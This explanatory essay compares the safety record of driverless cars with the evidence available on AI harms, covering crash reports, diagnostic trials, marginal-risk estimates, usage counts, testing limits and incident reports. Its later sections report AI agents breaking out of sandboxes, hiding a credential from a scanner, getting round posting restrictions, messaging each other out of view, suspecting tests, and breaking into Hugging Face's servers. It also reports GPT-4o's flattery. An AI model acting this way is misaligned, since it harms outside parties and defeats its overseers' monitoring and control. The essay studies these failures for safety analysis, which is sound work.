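On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a human operator at the wheel hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the federal accident investigators, reconstructs the last few seconds:

- The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and never predicted her path correctly.
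- It recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for it to avoid one. Uber had designed it not to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe, and to rely on the operator instead.
- The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about one second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

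The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but said Uber had contributed through an "inadequate safety culture". Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking during tests. It had reduced the crew from two operators to one and, although it had cameras in the cars, rarely checked whether operators were following its rules. The investigators also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

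After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and made the Volvo's safety systems available again. Neither measure required better driving software, so Uber could have had both from the start. *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* (Mathews, 2024) reports that Uber's self-driving unit never regained public trust and that Uber sold it two years later.

In a January 2024 Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives, Dave Lee writes that Waymo decided to build a fully self-driving car or nothing after its tests showed that drivers became complacent and tuned out when the car did part of the work. Tesla sold partial automation, and by June 2023 the Washington Post had counted 17 deaths and 736 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was a factor. Those counts don't show that Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving, because they come without a mileage figure. But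 the cases suggest that keeping a person nominally in charge is not always the cautious choice, which also matters for AI agents whose users are supposed to check every action.

### The Cruise crash and what the company left out

General Motors' Cruise moved faster than Waymo in San Francisco and was the first to run cars there without a safety driver. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The software didn't detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over, which is usually sensible after a crash, and dragged her more than 20 feet. She was seriously hurt.

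The company then gave regulators an incomplete account. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes a video call with NHTSA the next morning, in which employees summarised the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of the crash, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing. Cruise's written report that afternoon also left out the dragging. Cruise gave the agency the full video the same day, but did not correct the written account, even in another report ten days after the crash.

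Three weeks after the crash, the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives several grounds, including that the cars weren't safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise parted ways with almost all its executives. In November 2024, it admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine as part of a deal to defer prosecution. A month later, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

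The $500,000 fine was trivial. Mathews reports that Cruise cost General Motors $1.3 billion that year, or about $500,000 every three and a half hours. Losing the permits did far more damage, because Cruise had to keep paying for the business while a competitor expanded. Waymo, by contrast, reported its January 2026 crash with a child the day it happened and kept operating. The two crashes differed in other ways, so we can't tell from them how much Cruise's silence hurt it, but California listed misrepresentation as a separate reason for the suspension.

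It is also unclear how much the crash contributed to the closure. In its press release, GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market, and didn't mention safety. GM had obvious reasons to leave out an embarrassing crash. But Cruise had absorbed more than $10 billion over nine years with no profit in sight, so GM might eventually have closed it anyway.

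### Did the careful company win because it was careful?

A common fear about AI is that reckless companies will outcompete careful ones. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that treats AI as a "normal technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use driverless cars as evidence against this fear. They compare Waymo, which had a strong safety culture, with Cruise, Tesla and Uber, which took more risks. "Market success has been strongly correlated with safety," they write, and they think the correlation is causal. Lee draws the same lesson for AI companies: "A little caution can pay off."

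The Uber and Cruise cases support a causal link between safety and success, since a crash seriously damaged the business in both. The correlation alone is very weak evidence, because the most careful of four companies would be the most successful one time in four even if safety had nothing to do with success. Tesla is still competing, despite its reputation for using customers as testers. Ford and Volkswagen also gave up on robotaxis, and Mathews attributes the industry's retreats partly to cost.

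The few companies that survived are a small, biased sample. Waymo could afford to wait because it had Alphabet's money, but an equally careful company that ran out of money would not appear in stories about caution succeeding. Waymo also put cars on public roads long before it could prove they were safer, so its example does not support simply waiting. It was cautious mostly in refusing partial automation and expanding slowly. Second Thoughts makes a similar distinction, arguing that companies should deploy carefully while governments remove obstacles unrelated to safety.

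The pressure on Cruise also came more from a state regulator than from customers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this, saying that the threat of losing a licence restrained companies. The Uber and Cruise cars hit pedestrians, not passengers, so ride-hailing customers might have kept choosing the cheaper or quicker car. California could penalise a company for such injuries because it controlled the permits. The 2017 bills might have weakened that power, depending on how courts interpreted their limits on state rules about vehicle performance. The history therefore supports the view that companies benefit from safety where a regulator can stop unsafe ones, which is a narrower claim than that the market rewards safety.

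### Would AI developers feel the same pressure?

A car crash happens at a known time and place and usually leaves a damaged vehicle whose owner the police can identify. Harm from an AI model can be much harder to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a criminal who uses a model to write a phishing email, which tricks someone into giving away a password. The model may be unable to distinguish the request from one for ordinary marketing. The victim sees only the email and cannot tell which company's model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all.

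A developer has less incentive to prevent harms that are hard to trace to it. If *q* is the chance that people trace a harm to the developer, and *F* is what the developer then loses, its expected loss from that harm is *q* × *F*. For an easily traced crash, *q* is close to one. If people could trace only one AI-assisted fraud in 50, the developer would have to lose 50 times as much per traced case to have the same incentive as if every case were traced.

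Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the problem and use social media as their counter-example, because researchers still dispute how much harm its recommendation algorithms cause, and competition has pushed companies to rely on them more. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media.

Commercial pressure should work best when the paying customer suffers the harm and can see its source. A business whose AI agent deletes its files will probably complain, demand compensation or switch to another developer. The pressure is weaker when the victim is someone other than the customer, as with fraud, or when the fault stays hidden, as with a security flaw in code that nobody checks. For those harms, an AI developer is closer to Cruise's position before the regulator saw the video, although there may be no similar evidence for a regulator to find.

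The pressure also takes time to work. Uber sold its self-driving unit two years after the crash in Tempe, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis 14 months after the one in San Francisco. California acted within weeks, but only after someone had been hurt. An AI developer could release several new models before a lawsuit over the first one reached court. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a company might be so powerful that its eventual bankruptcy would be little comfort, because "it might take down civilization with it". They see concentrated power as a bigger problem than accidents, and would rather spread AI among many companies. That might limit the damage any one company could do, but it would also make it harder to trace harm to the company responsible.

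## Experiments and usage data: what general-purpose AI can be compared with

Even if people could trace every harm from an AI model to its developer, they would still need to know how much harm would have happened without the model. For driverless cars, police crash records provide most of that information. Nobody keeps a similar record of everything people do with a general-purpose model, but some individual uses allow a fairly similar comparison. Medical diagnosis is probably the best example, because doctors already do it and somebody can check their answers.

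### Diagnosing difficult cases

In October 2026, *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that Microsoft AI presented in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system runs AI models as a panel of simulated doctors. Each proposes a diagnosis, and the panel gives a final answer after tests, debate and checks. The system also weighs what each medical test is likely to reveal against its cost.

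Microsoft compared the system with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Neither saw the whole file at the start. They had to ask questions and order tests, as a doctor would with a new patient, and then commit to a diagnosis. The hardest cases were 304 from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and a second set came from American emergency admissions. These are the results according to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*:

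| Cases | Doctors' resources | Doctors correct | MAI-DxO correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | None | 22 percent | 83 percent |
| Very hard | Textbooks and web search | 36 percent | 83 percent |
| Emergency admissions | Not given | 47 percent | 80 percent |

Depending on the comparison, the system was almost four times, a little over twice or 1.7 times as accurate as the doctors. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, used the middle figure, which seems fair for the hard cases, since doctors in practice can look things up. In an earlier version of the study, from 2025, 21 American and British doctors had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, and scored 19.9 percent against 85 percent for the AI, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*.

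The comparison depends on the choice of doctors as well as the rules. 박 cites an objection from the news site TechCrunch that hospitals send cases this difficult to specialists or teams, not to generalists working alone. The emergency cases are a better benchmark because they are closer to a generalist's ordinary work. The AI's lead on those cases is smaller but still very large.

### From a correct diagnosis to a healthier patient

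Unlike Waymo's record of how many people were hurt, Microsoft's study measured how many answers were correct. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation "did not establish patient outcomes".

If 1,000 real patients resembled the emergency cases, the doctors would misdiagnose 530 of them and the AI 200, at the reported rates. If a wrong diagnosis does the same harm whoever makes it, the AI would prevent about 62 percent of the harm from misdiagnosis. But its advantage would disappear if each of its mistakes did 2.65 times as much harm as a doctor's (530 ÷ 200). That could happen if hospital staff stop looking once a computer gives them a confident answer. Because the difference in harm would have to be that large, the study is decent evidence that the system could help patients, but nobody has measured how harmful either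 kind of mistake is.

A correct diagnosis doesn't always help the patient either, since some diseases can't be treated and some patients would have recovered anyway. Medical journals also tend to publish cases because they are unusual, and The Stack asks whether the system is finding rare diseases rather than recognising common ones. A program that is good at rare diseases might order many needless scans for people with ordinary headaches. Microsoft says its system cut the estimated cost of diagnosis to between a third and a half of what existing systems spend, which counts somewhat against this worry.

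A bigger problem is that patients often use AI without a doctor. Andrew Bean and colleagues tested how well this works in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some had to use an AI model, while a control group could use any source. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, no better than the control group.

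Most of the benefit was lost in the conversation, because people left out details that the models needed or didn't use correct suggestions. The models in the trial are now old, and newer ones may well be better at getting those details from people. But a developer who had looked only at the 94.9 percent figure would have badly overestimated how much the models helped.

Microsoft has partnered with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to study MAI-DxO with real patients. 박 reports that the study has begun, while EconoTimes describes it as planned. If the study compares patients whose doctors use the system with similar patients whose doctors don't, it could produce something very like a human benchmark for this one use.

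### Marginal risk

For misuse, the relevant comparison is between what a criminal could do with the model and without it, and the difference is the marginal risk. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to assess this risk for open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024).

Their method starts from a specific threat, such as phishing emails to a company's staff. The analyst works out how much of this already happens and how well existing defences cope, then assesses what the model adds and how easily defenders could adapt. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked earlier research on misuse against these steps and found it insufficient to show how much risk open models added.

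For a crime that people attempt many times, the calculation is

$$\text{marginal risk} = N_1 p_1 - N_0 p_0,$$

where *N* is the number of attempts, *p* is the chance that each succeeds, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the world with the model and the world without it. Suppose that criminals make 10,000 fraud attempts without the model and 1 percent succeed, which is 100 frauds. With the model they make 30,000 attempts and 1.5 percent succeed, which is 450. The marginal risk is 350 frauds. Researchers who measured only the success rate would have predicted 50 extra frauds, because they would have missed the extra attempts.

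The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose each of ten releases makes a crime 10 percent more common than it was after the previous one. Each release looks fairly harmless compared with the one before, but after all ten, the crime is 2.6 times as common as it was at the start. Comparing each model with a world without AI would avoid this mistake, but that world gets harder to observe every year. Waymo's comparison is easier because human drivers still use the same streets as its cars.

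Developers don't always wait for proof of marginal risk before they restrict a model. In October 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), the limit applies even when the detail is available elsewhere online. A model can save someone the effort of gathering scattered facts, even though repeating public information adds nothing on a strict reading of marginal risk. Only a comparison of people with and without the model could show whether it saves enough effort to matter.

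### A trial of what AI adds

Hong and colleagues reported a comparison of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Earlier AI models had scored well on written biology tests, which raised the fear that they could help beginners acquire dangerous laboratory skills. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of tasks in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models.

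The models made no clear difference. Of the people who had them, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet. But the AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

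That range includes both a modest hindrance and a serious increase in risk. As with road deaths, successes were too rare for a small study to reveal much. The researchers had about 76 people in each group, but would have needed about 320 for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 percent. So the trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence that they added no risk.

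It is even weaker as evidence about the models of December 2026, which are far more capable. Trials with people take months to run and analyse, and by then developers may have released several new models. The participants were also volunteers with a few weeks to spend. A determined group with more time might gain more from a model, or might already have the skills and gain almost nothing.

Researchers can't ethically run a trial in which people try to cause real harm, though it would settle whether AI helps them do it. They have to choose safer tasks that need similar skills, and then judge how well success at those tasks predicts the ability to cause real harm.

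### Counts of users in distress

Developers of hosted models have plenty of data of another kind, since their own computers handle every conversation. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates of how often users show signs of a mental health crisis:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15 percent | 0.05 percent |
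| Psychosis or mania | 0.07 percent | 0.01 percent |
| Strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15 percent | 0.03 percent |

For suicide, the user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes less direct signs of suicidal thoughts.

These shares are small, but they represent many people. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculated that 0.15 percent of them was about 1.2 million people. By February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the number of weekly users above 900 million. If the share stayed the same, it would amount to about 1.35 million people every week.

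OpenAI warns that for events this rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers a lot. Suppose that 1,500 in every million users are at risk, and that a detector flags 90 percent of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. For every million users, it would flag 1,350 people correctly and 999 by mistake. The company would report a share of 0.23 percent instead of 0.15 percent, and more than two-fifths of the people flagged would not be at risk.

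A weekly share is also hard to compare with surveys that ask about the past year. The yearly share would be 0.15 percent of users if the same people showed these signs every week, and 7.8 percent if different people did each week. The published figures don't distinguish between the two.

But even a perfect count would not show whether ChatGPT helps or harms these people, because there is no comparison group. Suppose that without ChatGPT, one in 1,000 of the 1.2 million, or 1,200 people, would seriously harm themselves that week. OpenAI would publish the same figure of 1.2 million whether ChatGPT's replies lowered that number by 120 or raised it by 120.

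Without the model, the same people might have fared better because they would have called a friend, or worse because they had nobody to call. Comparing them with people who don't use ChatGPT would help only a little, since people who take their troubles to a chatbot may differ from those who don't in ways that affect their risk.

### Referrals to the police and reminders to take a break

OpenAI's announcement of 30 October 2026 has the same gap. The company said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September and promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

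The 200 referrals amount to one for every 4.5 million of February's 900 million weekly users. Nobody can tell whether that rate is high or low. If referrals doubled next quarter, the cause could be more dangerous users, better detection, a lower threshold for calling the police or more users overall.

One of the two cases that OpenAI linked to shows how hard it is to judge even a single referral. Brazilian authorities arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. They held him for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. The referral may have saved a child's life or put an innocent man in jail, and a count of referrals doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

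According to OpenAI's first report on teenage users, also from October, almost half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break paused or ended the chat within five minutes (凤凰网, *OpenAI首份青少年报告*, 2026). OpenAI took this as a sign that its measures work. But teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, so many would probably have stopped within five minutes without the reminder.

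This gap would be easy to fill. OpenAI could show the reminder to a random half of eligible users and compare how soon each half stops. Software companies run experiments like this all the time, so an AI developer is better placed than Waymo, which can't randomly assign people to drive themselves. An experiment on suicide would be much harder. It would be wrong for a company to withhold a safeguard it believes in, and the company doesn't have the medical records that show what happens after the chat ends. It could still introduce a new safeguard in some places before others and, with help from health services, compare the results. That would measure the effect of the safeguard, but not the effect of having ChatGPT at all.

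### Why tests are an imperfect guide to use

Developers have no usage data for a new model before its release, so they rely on tests. OpenAI published test results for its October 2025 update alongside estimates from real conversations, so the two can be compared. The test figures below are calculated from OpenAI's scores for the new and previous versions of GPT-5.

| Type of conversation | Fall in undesired responses, tests | Fall in undesired responses, real use |
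|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 89 percent | 65 percent |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61 percent | 65 percent |
| Emotional reliance | 94 percent | about 80 percent |

The tests got the direction of change right every time, but twice they overstated the improvement. OpenAI picks test cases that are likely to produce bad responses, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The standard for judging responses is also somewhat unclear, since clinicians who rated them as desirable or undesirable agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

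Outsiders have an even harder time matching their tests to real use. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, and rated the product an unacceptable risk. The testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parent accounts, and none of the parent accounts received an alert.

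OpenAI answered that the tests did not accurately reflect how the safeguards work, because alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account. Common Sense Media, the non-profit behind the assessment, replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts arrived only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, according to 凤凰网. Even if OpenAI is right about most of the tests, a parent who links an account because of a crisis would face the same delay as the testers. OpenAI could settle much of this dispute by publishing how often and how quickly real parents receive alerts.

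Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment meant to separate a model from other systems, to test whether its AI agents would take credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

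The 92 percent fall is probably a real improvement. But the 3.1 percent is a share of scenarios that Anthropic designed to tempt the model, so it can't be multiplied by the number of real tasks to predict how many will go wrong. Waymo's injury rate can be used that way because it comes from ordinary trips.

The models may also act differently in a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of it before release, and in one test the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

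If *s* is the share of test scenarios in which a model suspects a test, *v* its rate of unsafe action in those, and *u* its rate in the rest, then the test measures

$$s \times v + (1-s) \times u.$$

If the 96 percent also applied to Anthropic's sandbox scenarios, which is only a guess because the tests were different, just 4 percent of the scenarios would show what the model does when it suspects nothing. The rate of unsafe actions in that 4 percent would be about 78 percent (0.031 ÷ 0.04) if every unsafe action occurred there, and zero if none did. Both extremes are unlikely, but both are consistent with the overall score of 3.1 percent.

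Suspecting a test can make models behave worse as well as better. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

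Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. That seems right, because a model that wrongly takes real people for simulated ones can hurt them. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, since the model might have behaved well only because it suspected a test. So tests are better at showing that a model is unsafe than at showing that it is safe, which is a problem for a developer who wants to use them to justify a release.

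### Adding the comparisons together

Suppose that researchers overcame all these problems for each use of a model separately. To decide whether the release as a whole did more good than harm, they would still have to add the uses together:

$$\text{net benefit} = \sum_k E_k\,(v_k b_k - w_k h_k).$$

For each use *k*, *E* is the amount of use, *b* and *h* are the benefit and harm per unit of use, and *v* and *w* are the weights given to that benefit and harm. Both benefit and harm are measured against what would have happened without the model. RAND's calculation for driverless cars is a special case with one use, measured in miles, and one kind of outcome, deaths, so it needs no weights.

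For a general-purpose model, it is hard even to choose a unit for *E*. The data so far come in weekly users, messages, diagnoses and test scenarios, and none of these units suits every use. Minutes, which might look like the best equivalent of miles, have the same problem. An AI agent can do a lot of damage in one minute. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) also reports that less than 2 percent of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours without a break. Twelve teenagers who each spend 15 minutes on homework use as many minutes as one who talks to it alone for three hours, but the risks could be very different.

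The choice of unit can change how much more common one problem looks than another. In OpenAI's figures, strong emotional attachment is about twice as common as signs of psychosis or mania when measured by users, and about three times as common when measured by messages.

The weights are harder because they depend on values as well as facts. Economists have exchange rates for some outcomes, such as the value of a year of life that Jones used. With those, a government could weigh better diagnoses against extra suicides, although many people would dislike the exercise. There is no agreed rate for a teenager's dependence on a chatbot or for a false arrest, but it is still possible to calculate how large a weight would have to be to change the decision. If a release saves ten million hours of work and leads to 1,000 extra frauds, it does more good than harm only if people regard one fraud as less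 bad than the loss of 10,000 hours. Most people would probably accept that trade easily for a small fraud, but much less easily for one that takes somebody's life savings. The people who lose the money are also mostly different from those who save the hours.

A hospital can avoid much of this by approving MAI-DxO for diagnosis alone and comparing it with the doctors who work there. A developer that releases a general-purpose model makes it available for all these uses at once, and can't use good results in medicine to predict how much fraud to expect.

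Some possible harms have never happened, so there is no data on them. Suppose researchers had measured everything else and found that a model saves 1,000 lives a year on balance. An added risk of one in eight million per year that the model leads to the death of all eight billion people would cancel that benefit in expectation. No such catastrophe has happened in the four years since OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but four years is too short to rule out a risk anywhere near that small.

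Engineers sometimes estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened by listing the steps that would lead to it and multiplying their probabilities. One step towards an AI catastrophe would be a model taking a dangerous action when it had the chance. The evidence on how likely that is comes mostly from tests, which the model may recognise as such.

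## Incident reports: how far harm spread and what could be undone

In several AI incidents of 2026, models being tested broke into the systems of people who had no part in the test. Reports of such incidents show how far a failure spread, how soon people noticed it, and whether anyone could undo the cause or the harm. They can't show how often failures happen, because companies don't publish how many runs went well. When driverless cars failed, the operator could usually stop them within hours.

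### The night Waymo's cars stalled together

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and put out the traffic lights in a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm before they proceed. Slotkin writes in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, an essay in favour of driverless cars, that the requests came in faster than the remote staff could clear them. Fortune (2025) reported that cars waited in the road with their hazard lights flashing, some in the middle of a ride.

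Most crossings went well. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to a company statement quoted in eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*. Slotkin adds that none of the cars crashed and nobody was injured. Waymo blamed the gridlock mainly on the outage. That is plausible, since human drivers had no traffic lights either, but clusters of stopped cars must have made it worse.

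This was a correlated failure, in which the same fault appears in many copies of a system at once. Suppose remote staff can answer ten requests a minute and five normally arrive. If a blackout raises that to 20, the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last will wait another half an hour. Asking a person is a good safeguard when one car is confused, but SiliconANGLE's *Waymo updates its fleet of driverless robotaxis* (2025) explains that it failed here because so many cars needed help at once.

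Waymo was at least able to pause its whole service that evening, according to Reuters' *Waymo to update software after San Francisco power outage snarls self-driving vehicles* (2025). It then told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. On 23 December, it promised an update for the whole fleet. Smart Cities Dive reports that the update gives cars more information about regional power cuts, so fewer should need to request human help.

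### A recall without a trip to the garage

The owner of a recalled car usually takes it to a dealer, but Waymo can carry out a recall by updating the software on every car, as it did after one drove into floodwater in April 2026. In June, the company recalled the software on all its vehicles again, this time because several had entered stretches of highway closed for construction. Slotkin writes that Waymo also suspended highway driving.

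The suspension is the more useful of the two remedies. Engineers may need weeks to work out why a car misreads a construction site, but an operator can remove highways from the operational design domain at once, without knowing the cause. The cars can keep driving where the fault doesn't matter. A developer who wants to stop a general-purpose model from doing one kind of task has to rely on the model, or on a filter, to recognise that task.

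Neither remedy can undo a death, but ordinary crashes are local, so stopping the cars is enough to limit the damage.

### An attack on a whole fleet

A deliberate attack would be much worse than a power cut, because the attacker would choose the moment and wouldn't want the cars to stop safely. In 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep over the internet while a journalist was driving it on a highway. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles. There is no public record of anyone doing the same to a driverless fleet, but RAND left this possibility out of its model.

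If an attacker took over all of the roughly 3,500 cars in Waymo's flood recall and one in ten of them killed somebody, 350 people would die. Waymo drives a little over 200 million miles a year, and human drivers would kill about 2.3 people over that distance. Even if Waymo's cars never killed anyone otherwise, about a 1-in-150 chance of such an attack each year would cancel out the lives they saved.

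A bigger fleet saves more lives but also gives the attacker more cars, so the one-in-150 figure stays about the same while the number of people an attack could kill grows. If driverless cars did a tenth of all American driving, at 50,000 miles each a year, there would be about 6.7 million of them. An attack on all of them with the same success rate would kill some 670,000 people, as many as die on American roads in 18 years.

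These odds are invented, and an attacker would probably find it harder to take over several companies' fleets than one. But the harm from driverless cars is limited partly because there are so few of them. People who argue for early release assume that the fleet will eventually be very large, and by then an average crash rate will be a much poorer guide to the worst that could happen. A regulator could still limit the harm somewhat by requiring separate software or networks for different parts of the fleet, and a way to stop the cars that doesn't depend on the system under attack.

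### Four days of flattery

The closest AI equivalent to Waymo's updates is a change to a hosted model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, and people posted examples of it praising plainly bad ideas. Over the weekend, OpenAI recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday, 28 April, it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

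OpenAI's later account of what went wrong shows the risk of trusting either tests or users too much. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests and in a trial with a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. One contributing cause of the flattery was that OpenAI had given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward agreement. Learning from users had therefore helped to create a fault that became clear once more people used the model.

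Four days is a quick recovery, but ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and a hosted update changes the model for nearly all of them at once. If one in a million had acted on bad advice that the older version wouldn't have given, that would be 500 people, and restoring the old version wouldn't reverse what they had done. Nobody knows the true number. A Waymo update reaches only a few thousand cars, and the damage from a crash is visible, but nobody outside the conversation could see most effects of the GPT-4o update.

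### A result that others had already copied

In its July 2026 account of a model built to work alone for long periods, OpenAI describes a much smaller release, limited to some of its own staff, whom it monitored. The model often kept trying when it hit a restriction, whereas earlier models had usually given up. In one case it concealed a login credential from a scanner that would have blocked it. OpenAI's existing tests had missed such behaviour, partly because each step could look acceptable on its own.

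OpenAI paused access and rebuilt the safeguards. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions over longer sessions, and added a monitor that reviews the session as a whole and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated all the missed ones low-severity. One missed action was a command to shut down every process the model was allowed to stop, which failed only because it timed out. "Low-severity" seems slightly generous for that command, although the processes were on a single research machine.

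The incidents so far support limited, monitored use, but one failure reached outside the company. During an internal test, OpenAI gave the model a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the model found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post the result only in the company's internal chat, but the challenge's rules called for entrants to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent about an hour finding a way around its restrictions and posted the result on GitHub.

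OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other participants had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries cite it. One of the six came from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that an outside company was testing on the same challenge, so one developer's leaked result spread to another developer's model. The leak did no obvious harm and may even have helped people. If the model had posted a dangerous method or somebody's private data, others would likewise have seen it before OpenAI closed the entry.

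### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI published that account on 20 July. The same day, its investigators connected another group of its agents to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents had been taking a cybersecurity test in closed environments that were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI wanted to know the most they could do, so it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The main model involved was one it never intended to release. Copies of that model, working on separate tasks, found ways to leave messages for each other and to get online, and went looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the sequence:

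- On 12 May, an agent left the first message for others.
- In late May, an OpenAI team saw some of this activity, including forbidden internet access, but the warning didn't reach the people who later had to act on it.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff rebuilt it by 8 July without understanding how the agents had used it, and the agents regained internet access that day.
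- On 11 July, agents got into Hugging Face's servers.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion.
- On 19 July, an OpenAI security alarm went off, and the company began stopping the runs.

The alarm came eight days after the break-in, nearly eight weeks after staff first saw warning signs, and three days after the victim had told the public. Agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They had also used a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, as a base. Fortune (2026) counts four affected services besides Hugging Face. Many of the agents already had the answer they needed and kept going only because they had read that the test would require more. The test did not require more, so attacking Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

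Unlike Waymo's cars, which stalled at the same time for the same reason, these agents passed the problem on to each other. Suppose 1,000 copies work in isolation and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out. On average, one escapes. The chance that at least one finds a way out is 63 percent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If the copies can share what they find, all 1,000 could then use it, and the average rises to about 630 escapes.

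That calculation overstates how alike the copies were. Some agents read the messages, described the activity as unethical and refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from taking private data. But the refusals didn't prevent the intrusion, so the variety among copies was only weak protection.

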